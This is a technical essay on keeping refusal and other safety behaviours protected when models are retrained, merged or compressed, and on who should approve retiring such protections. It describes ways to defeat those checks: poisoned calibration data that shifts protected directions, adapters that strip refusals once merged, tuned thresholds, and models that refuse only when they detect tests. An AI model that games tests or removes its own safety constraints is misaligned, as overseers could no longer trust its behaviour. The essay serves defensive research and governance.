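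There is also a reason to make safety protections harder to correct than task protections are to release. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* argues that models usually lose capabilities gradually and recoverably under further training, but can lose safety suddenly. SafeAnchor's unprotected model fits this only in part, since its safety score fell by 8 to 18 points with every domain rather than collapsing all at once. Developers also find out about needless refusals more easily than unsafe answers, because a user whose harmless translation request is refused can complain, while one who obtains instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it.

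Developers could attach a date to each exemption to keep old mistakes from becoming permanent. If the exemption expires on that date, the next capacity-recovery run can release the directions if nobody has renewed it. A date that only requires a review leaves the protection in place until someone has tested it and decided to change it.

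## How retirement and merging criteria can be manipulated

A review of an exemption, like any decision to retire a protection, relies on measurements whose inputs someone could tamper with. The result can also be wrong without tampering. Ordinary training may have changed the model, or a team short of capacity may have adjusted a threshold until the software allowed the release it wanted.

| Criterion | Who can influence the input | Possible false conclusion | Check |
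|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | Users, and the operator who chooses the period and the request classifier | Nobody needs the behaviour | Recount from unfiltered logs over a period fixed beforehand |
| Energy ranking | Suppliers of calibration data, and the model being trained | A direction is too weak to keep | Recompute with parts of the data left out, and with the original model |
| Similarity score | Adapter authors | Two components are safe to merge | Test the merged result, including after further training |
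| Probe result | The team running the update, and the model being trained | The behaviour survived | Use probes that the team has not seen |
| Task label | Whoever registers the basis | An alignment protection is only a task protection | Run a trial release |

### What each criterion depends on

An operator who needs capacity can lower a usage count without falsifying anything, by measuring during a quiet period or using a classifier that recognises only obvious requests. A developer might instead measure how much later tasks use a protected part of the network, but low use is normal. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, compared the neurons that five tasks relied on and found an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two. An early task could therefore look unused by this measure even though people still need it.

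Energy rankings depend on the calibration data. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, worked out how far a limited change to a data set can turn its leading PCA directions. They measure the size of the change, η, as the square root of the summed squared alterations. In the simplest case, the examples all point in independent directions and the basis keeps every direction they span. A rank-one change, such as altering a single example, can then turn the subspace by at most

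arcsin(η/σ),

where σ is the smallest singular value. If η is half of σ, the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces can reach 30°. Once η exceeds σ, it can reach 90°.

A small change to the calibration data can alter which directions a truncated basis keeps if the last singular value kept is close to the first one dropped. If these values are 2.1 and 2.0, a change of size just over 0.1 can make the two directions swap places. The energy of that change is only about 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a calibration set with a total energy of several thousand. Sampling noise can cause the same swap, so the trainer can repeat the SVD with different parts of the data left out to check for it. If a direction is kept in some runs but not in others, the trainer should retain it until a test shows whether it affects behaviour.

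The model being trained also affects the ranking because it produces the activations. If later training has weakened its response to harmful requests, the refusal direction may carry less energy, and this damage will look like evidence that the direction no longer matters. Running the same calibration set through the original model would reveal the drop in energy.

Probe results vary with the form of the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning nine open models on insecure computer code. The models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. The rate doubled when the testers asked for answers in a structured data format, so a team that tested only ordinary prose would have measured half the higher rate.

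Someone who wanted a release to pass could also choose a mix of topics that hid a decline in one of them. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the original models. Average misalignment rose in many categories but fell for copyright in both families. If probe requests leak into the training data, the model may learn to refuse those requests and few others. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might also refuse only in tests.

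Task labels are easy to change because they are only text. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) points out that a publisher may carelessly or deliberately leave refusal out of an adapter, and a label such as "medical" would look the same either way. Checking the labels on individual training examples does not solve this. *PACOL* (2023) caused forgetting using poisoned examples with unchanged labels, which were harder for data filters to detect than examples from other attacks.

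### Safety loss in merging

Merging can spread a fault from one component to the whole merged model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, in *Model merging and safety alignment*, found that several popular methods for merging language models passed on misalignment along with expertise. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, reports that adapters can pass safety checks individually yet remove most refusals once merged, and that scoring adapters by their similarity to a safety direction did not clearly separate these from harmless ones.

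Similarity scores can still help catch adapters that are unsafe by accident, but they may miss one deliberately designed to pass. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes an earlier method, SafeMERGE, which compares a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one layer by layer and reverts the layers whose updates differ too much in direction. The method reduced harmful outputs with a negligible loss of usefulness.

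Many merges do no harm, and the outcome evidently depends on which models the developer merges. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models, and the merged models answered almost no plain harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety. But *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging instruction-tuned models back towards their base models lowered their safety scores on a toxicity test, with no attacker involved.

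These studies merged weights, so testing right after merging could reveal the damage. A merge of protected bases must be tested after further training. As with trial releases, the developer can test only the planned combinations, because even 100 adapters form 4,950 pairs.

### Drift without an attacker

Harmless training data can also weaken refusal, and some examples do far more damage than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach and colleagues measured the size of the gradient that each example in Dolly, a collection of 15,000 benign instructions with answers, produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, the 3,000 with gradients closest to the median, and 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged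 by another model.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The high-gradient set caused more than four times the median set's increase in unsafe answers on Qwen and seven times on Llama. This shows that the same number of benign examples can do very different amounts of harm. The experiment trained on each set separately and did not divide the total drift among examples, so it does not support the summary people sometimes give, that a minority of examples causes most of the drift.

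In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, the high-gradient answers averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 54.6 in the median group. Many were answers to classification tasks or short factual questions, and their gradients were large because the model would normally have answered at greater length. These examples were not disguised attacks, so a filter for dangerous content would have no basis for removing them.

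Bach and colleagues also trained models on four ordinary tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen-2.5 gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 10.2% after training only on examples with gradients near the median. O-LoRA, which keeps the tasks' adapters apart, was the tested method most similar to a protected subspace. It reduced the average rate to 16.5%, but the standard deviation was 19.7 points, mostly because of differences between stages, so it did not protect refusal reliably.

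Capping the size of each gradient reduced the rate only to 31.2%, so Bach and colleagues argue that the choice of examples matters more than the size of their gradients. Their use of a version of Adam weakens this evidence, because Adam's rescaling can undo much of the effect of a cap.

A trainer who recomputes an energy ranking after such a sequence could find that the refusal direction has weakened and retire it, even though nobody intended this. The size of the drift would be a poor warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained four models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless training moved two of the models 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous training did. But after harmless training, less than 0.5% of each model's answers were misaligned, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous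 training.

A monitor using seven alignment-related measurements missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints in a separate test, while monitors based on random directions missed 43.9%. During a trial release, the developer should therefore record both how far the weights move and which behaviours that movement affects.

### Poisoned data in continual learning

Most attacks on continual learning have tried to make a model forget. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) found that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to harm image classifiers. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, lowered performance on a chosen earlier task in networks trained with EWC and a similar method. They attribute the weakness to the trainer's limited access to old data, which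 prevents the trainer from tracking performance on each task. This is a reason to keep probes for old behaviours even when privacy rules require the developer to delete the training data. The attacker may not need old data either. Abbasi et al. (2024), in *BrainWash*, caused forgetting using only the current weights and the latest task's data.

*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studied poisoning that makes a later task hard to learn. In more than 4,480 simulations on two small image benchmarks, all three continual-learning methods tested were vulnerable. A trainer could mistake the difficulty for a shortage of capacity and retire protections that weren't causing it. Training on the task again without projection would reveal the mistake, because the task would still be hard to learn.

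Protection can also preserve a planted behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that behaviours planted by existing methods faded after two or three further tasks, but those tied to stable parts of the network persisted under six continual-learning algorithms. None of the six stores a protected basis, but if a trainer computes one from a model that already contains such a behaviour, an exemption could help the behaviour survive.

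No published work appears to attack the retirement, merging or compression of a protected subspace. *BrainWash* lists gradient projection among the existing approaches but focuses on methods that penalise weight changes. Hard projection should weaken any attack that works by changing the weights along protected directions, but it offers no defence if the attacker influences which directions are protected.

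Poisoning can be impossible to distinguish from an honest change of task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves that if an attacker can shift the data in a fixed proportion of all tasks, in some cases no method that penalises weight changes can guarantee that the model's error converges to the best achievable level. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, a check that compares consecutive updates can restore the guarantee. The developer can restore a protection without first establishing intent, because the damage to refusal is the same whether it came from an attack or from short answers in the Dolly dataset.

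### Tuning a threshold until the release passes

A team can also reach the wrong conclusion with accurate data. Suppose a harmful release has a 10% chance of passing any one trial by luck. If the team runs the trial seven times with new random seeds, it has a 52% chance of at least one pass. If it reports only the pass, the evidence looks sound.

A team could also make the drug-dose direction m releasable by raising the exemption cut-off to just above m's cosine with the refusal direction. The team may sincerely believe that the original cut-off was too strict.

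The remedy is to set the criteria, the number of trials and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and to log every attempt. These criteria can turn out to be wrong, so the team needs a way to change them. One option is to apply a new threshold only from the next capacity-recovery run, after the team has checked which earlier decisions it would have reversed. This makes it harder to choose a threshold to suit one release, although a team that plans ahead could still do so.

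### Technical defences and their limits

A team that runs the update without access to the probe set can't train on the questions or choose easy ones. This protection weakens over time because the team learns something about the probes from each reported result, particularly if it receives scores for individual hazards. The people who hold the probes can replace some after each run while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

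A record of each basis's origin should include the calibration data, the model version, the energy threshold and every later merge. Someone else can then rebuild the basis and compare it with the stored one, which would expose a substituted basis or a false label. But if the calibration data was poisoned, rebuilding from an accurate record produces the same faulty basis, so it also matters who supplied the data.

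A minimum rank stops a run from removing all the safety directions, but the run could still replace every one of them. A stricter minimum coverage rule could require at least 95% of the energy along each original safety direction to remain in the protected subspace. This prevents gradual replacement but also preserves any mistake in the original basis.

A delay before release takes effect gives people time to object while the protection is still in force. The developer can't learn how the model will behave after release just by waiting, because training during the delay still cannot change the weights along the protected directions. The developer has to use the time to run a trial release on a copy, collect more usage data, or have another team recompute the basis. The new task has to wait for the capacity, so operators under pressure will want to shorten the delay.

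The most direct way to check an energy ranking is to compare the resulting basis with one computed independently. A second team collects its own calibration examples, computes a basis from them, and measures the principal angles between the two bases. The largest angle is more informative than the average overlap, which can stay close to 1 even when one basis lacks the direction that controls refusal. Honest differences between calibration sets can also produce a large angle, so a mismatch does not prove tampering, but it is a reason to test the direction on which the bases disagree.

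Two teams can still make the same mistake if they draw on the same public lists of harmful requests. They can also arrive at the same faulty basis if both use a model whose refusals have already weakened, so at least one team should work from a saved copy of the original model.

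## Who decides that a protection may be retired

When two teams compute different bases, someone has to choose which directions to keep. But in routine capacity recovery, it's possible that no one considers a particular protection, because a parameter an engineer set earlier already determines whether it is kept.

### Decisions hidden in default settings

Whoever sets the energy threshold also decides which behaviours the model may lose. In the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 in the calibration set was harmful, the basis held 120 directions at a 99% threshold and 17 at 95%. An engineer thinking only of average accuracy could therefore release 103 directions, possibly including the one that controls refusal, by changing one number in a configuration file.

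A rank limit can also retire a direction that nobody has judged obsolete. If a safety basis can hold only eight directions, adding a ninth means dropping one. A refresh schedule repeats this choice throughout training. When Subspace Tuning refreshes every 10 steps, it recomputes the protected set in every weight matrix 300 times over a 3,000-step run, and any refresh can release a direction.

Recruitment software offers a close parallel. CERRE, a European policy centre whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, describes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) a personnel department that lowers its shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This may change the system's risk profile even though no code or training data has changed. Lowering an energy threshold is harder to notice, because the model behaves the same until later training overwrites something.

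A developer can make these decisions explicit by running the old and new settings on the same saved activations and listing every direction that would lose protection. Someone can then approve or reject the list.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Only the measurements it receives | None of its own, but its settings reflect its designer's | Seconds | None, unless a named person owns the rule |
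| Training team | The basis, the data and the new task | To free capacity and finish on time | Hours or days | To managers who may notice delays sooner than lost refusals |
| Separate safety function | Hazards and how to test for them | To prevent harm, even at a high cost in new learning | Days or weeks | To the developer's leadership |
| Deploying organisation | Who still uses the behaviour | To get a model that suits its own users | Weeks | To its customers and regulators |
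| Outside assessor | Failures seen at other developers | To protect its reputation, and perhaps to keep a client | Weeks or months | To its client or to a public authority |
| AI system | Every log and test result it can read | Uncertain, because training may have given it unintended goals | Minutes | None, unless a named person signs |

The training team understands the technical details best, but it also needs the capacity that retiring a protection would free. If retiring one turns out to be a mistake, a different team may be training the model by the time the damage appears. Even a team that accepts a rule can break it by accident. OpenAI aims not to score a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because enough of that pressure could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it accidentally did so with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear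 damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Software that blocks prohibited steps would help prevent such accidents.

A safety team has the opposite bias. People will blame it for a harmful release but probably not for a skill the model failed to learn, so it may reject nearly every request to retire a protection. The developer can limit this by requiring a reason for each rejection and recording how much the retained protection lowers accuracy on new tasks.

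A deploying organisation can confirm that its own staff no longer use a behaviour, but not that other organisations have stopped using it. If 200 companies share a model, a task that one company no longer needs may still be part of daily work at another.

Outside assessors can find problems that insiders have missed. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October 2026 with tighter controls. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. To judge whether a protection may be retired, an assessor would need the weights, the stored bases and the calibration data. With only the developer's written summary, it could check the reasoning but not the measurements.

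### Automating the decision

The best argument for automation is the amount of work. Suppose a model stores a basis for each of 200 weight matrices and a task has 64 vectors in each. Retiring the task then requires a decision on 12,800 vectors. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 213 hours, and would probably start approving them without much thought. Software can apply the same test to every vector, log each result, and rerun old decisions under a proposed rule to show which ones would change.

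A capacity-recovery system could keep a protection by default if approval to retire it does not arrive in time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported a similar default at OpenAI, which halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The case against automation is that a rule repeats its mistakes everywhere, and because the damage is delayed, nobody corrects them quickly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed releases would affect refusal, and a rule flags 18 of them along with 82 harmless ones. People who review only the 100 flagged cases never see the two it missed. Checking a random 50 of the other 900 would find at least one of the two only about 11% of the time. A person is also needed to explain to anyone injured why the developer accepted the risk.

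An AI system could do better than a fixed rule. It could read usage logs, notice that a direction for legal questions also activates on requests for forged documents, and propose a new test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a similar division of labour for training data, with OpenAI recommending that AI agents clean it and people also review it.

Letting an AI system approve releases is riskier, particularly if it is a copy of the model in training, because it would then decide which of its own constraints later training may remove. Even if it didn't want to escape them, it could decide badly, since a model whose refusals have weakened may also judge poorly whether a refusal matters. OpenAI warns that people could lose practical control of AI development if AI systems take over more of the research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns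 of autonomous AI risks*. The warning is about research as a whole, but letting an AI system approve changes to alignment protections would hand over a sensitive part of it.

If software wrongly keeps a protection, the developer loses some capacity until the next run, but if it wrongly releases one, later training may destroy a behaviour that is hard to recover. Software can therefore safely decide to keep a protection, and it could also release task protections that showed no effect on alignment in a trial release. A named person should approve any other release. An AI system could gather evidence, propose a release or object to one, but its approval should not replace that person's.

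### Rules for systems that keep changing

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) foresaw it. Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, in the wording before the July 2026 amendments, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

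Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This procedure shows whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

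Neither provision mentions protected subspaces or limits which learned behaviours an update may overwrite. A provider could argue that releasing a protected subspace is not yet a substantial modification, because the weights and outputs stay the same. A later update that destroys refusal clearly changes the system, but it is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. The high-risk requirements cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and robustness, so the provider would have to show how refusal contributes to them.

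Suppose a provider documents that its software will release the weakest 5% of directions every month. This describes the procedure in advance but not its effect on behaviour, which depends on data the provider has not yet seen. CERRE argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so announcing the procedure should not authorise every result. But it points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A broad definition would leave more releases to their own judgement.

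For most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and education, the provider does the assessment itself. Some other systems require an outside assessor, called a notified body. Under the procedure in *Annex 7*, SpringLex's unofficial copy of that part of the Act, the notified body examines certain changes the provider proposes.

The main duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the high-risk classification, requirements and operators' duties from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The clause that sets these dates does not mention the section containing Article 43, but a conformity assessment has little to test until the requirements apply. The Omnibus replaces paragraph 3 of Article 43 and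 leaves paragraph 4 unchanged.

High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provider of an older system might therefore have to decide whether releasing a refusal protection is a significant design change, and the amendment contains no example that settles the question.

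Responsibility can also move to the deploying organisation. A company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This could help the company learn whether a task protection also supports refusal, but the article does not specifically require a record of shared directions.

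This applies only to high-risk systems. CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Its proposed guidance would list fine-tuning, unlearning and changes to safety thresholds among the changes that may affect a high-risk system's compliance. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

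The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets medical device makers describe changes in advance, but it reviews their plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of a marketing submission, the manufacturer doesn't need another submission for each change the plan describes. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

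The guidance covers only medical devices, and the FDA says its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's summary contains no rule about which learned behaviours an update may overwrite.

Its three-part plan would still suit capacity recovery. A developer could name the kinds of task protection it expects to retire, describe the trial release and pass mark, and assess which other behaviours share the protected directions. A reviewer would then approve the limits before the developer needed the capacity. A proposal outside those limits, such as one that affected refusal, would need separate approval.

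### What OpenAI's frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for retiring a protection would also have to cover later training that might change the protected behaviour.

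Releasing a protection during a frontier reinforcement learning run would fall within the scope of this documentation, but releasing one during ordinary fine-tuning might not. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines do not cover deployment. It lists measures including blocking thresholds when models recognise tests, tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts, and automatic pauses. None of these specifies which earlier behaviours an update may overwrite.

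OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a board committee may oversee them. Retiring a protection mid-stage would not by itself trigger a safety review, so later training could overwrite a refusal before the next review. The post also describes stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which could reveal the loss if the tests included the relevant hazard.

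OpenAI's broader risk framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a different trigger. It applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. Losing a refusal may add no capability, since the model may already have been able to answer. OpenAI also reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but the models could be updated many times in that period.

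### A release that includes a shared basis

Suppose a developer serves law firms with a model whose layers are 4,096 directions wide. The developer protects at most 3,072 directions in each layer and has reached that limit, so it must release some before it can protect a new task on employment contracts. The training team proposes retiring the protection for questions about a tenancy law that parliament replaced three years ago.

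That protection contains 64 directions in each layer. Other legal tasks still need nine, so retirement would free 55. But 15 of those also help the model recognise and refuse requests to forge a court's eviction order. The team runs a trial release on copies of the model, with 1,000 probe requests for forged court documents:

| Version | Accuracy on employment contracts | Refusal of forgery requests |
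|---|---|---|
| Nothing released | 70.4% | 96% |
| 40 unshared directions released | 71.6% | 95% |
| All 55 released | 71.9% | 84% |

Releasing the 15 shared directions adds only 0.3 points of accuracy but lowers refusal by another 11 points. The developer should therefore keep them and consider the other 40 separately. The one-point fall in refusal from releasing those 40 could be due to chance, but the true fall could also be nearly three points. If the new task needs 48 protected directions, the team must find another eight elsewhere or use only 40.

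The record needs enough detail for someone outside the team to check the decision and reverse it:

| Entry | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
| Need | The protection limit, and how much of the new task's gradient projection removes |
| Scope | The 40 vectors proposed for release in each layer, and the 24 that stay |
| Obsolescence | The date of the new law, a year of usage counts, and confirmation from the firms that no open case needs the old law |
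| Shared functions | The nine directions that other tasks need, the 15 that refusal needs, and the total refusal energy along the other 40 |
| Origin | The calibration data, model version and threshold behind each basis |
| Tests | The pass mark, the date someone set it, and every trial result |
| Reversal | The saved vectors, the old layer responses and a full copy of the model |
| People | Who proposed, tested, approved or objected, and why |

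The safety function could veto the release of the 15 shared directions and demand more tests of the other 40. A law firm could object if it still had cases under the old law. But the firms' approval should not be enough to release a refusal protection, because a forged eviction order would harm tenants, who are not party to the decision. Only a named executive outside the training team should be able to overrule the safety function, in writing and after an independent assessment. If nobody decides by the deadline, the protection stays in place.

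Rules about planned changes might miss a change's effects on other functions that share the same subspace. CERRE gives the example of a hospital system that updates its risk scores under an approved plan and disrupts another system that relies on them. Similarly, a plan to retire old legal tasks might cover the tenancy questions even if nobody has assessed how the change affects the model's response to forgery requests.

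After approving the release of the 40 directions, the developer should run the probes after every later task. It could reverse the release if refusal fell below 93%, three points under the original rate. With 1,000 probes, a model that still refused 96% of the time would almost never trigger a reversal by chance. But if the true rate had fallen to 94%, a single test would trigger one only about 9% of the time. The developer therefore needs a second trigger, such as a 25% fall in the average refusal margin.

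The retirement should also be reversed if changes along the released directions are larger than those in the trial, or if a firm is found to still have an open case under the old law. If the team decides to train on court forms, which the trial did not include, it should restore the protection until it has run a new trial.

Software can pause training and restore the 40 vectors without waiting for approval, since the only immediate loss is capacity. If the employment task has already filled the freed slots, each layer will protect 3,112 directions, so the limit must allow a temporary excess. People should decide whether to also repair the weights, because the repair could remove some of what the model has learned about employment contracts.
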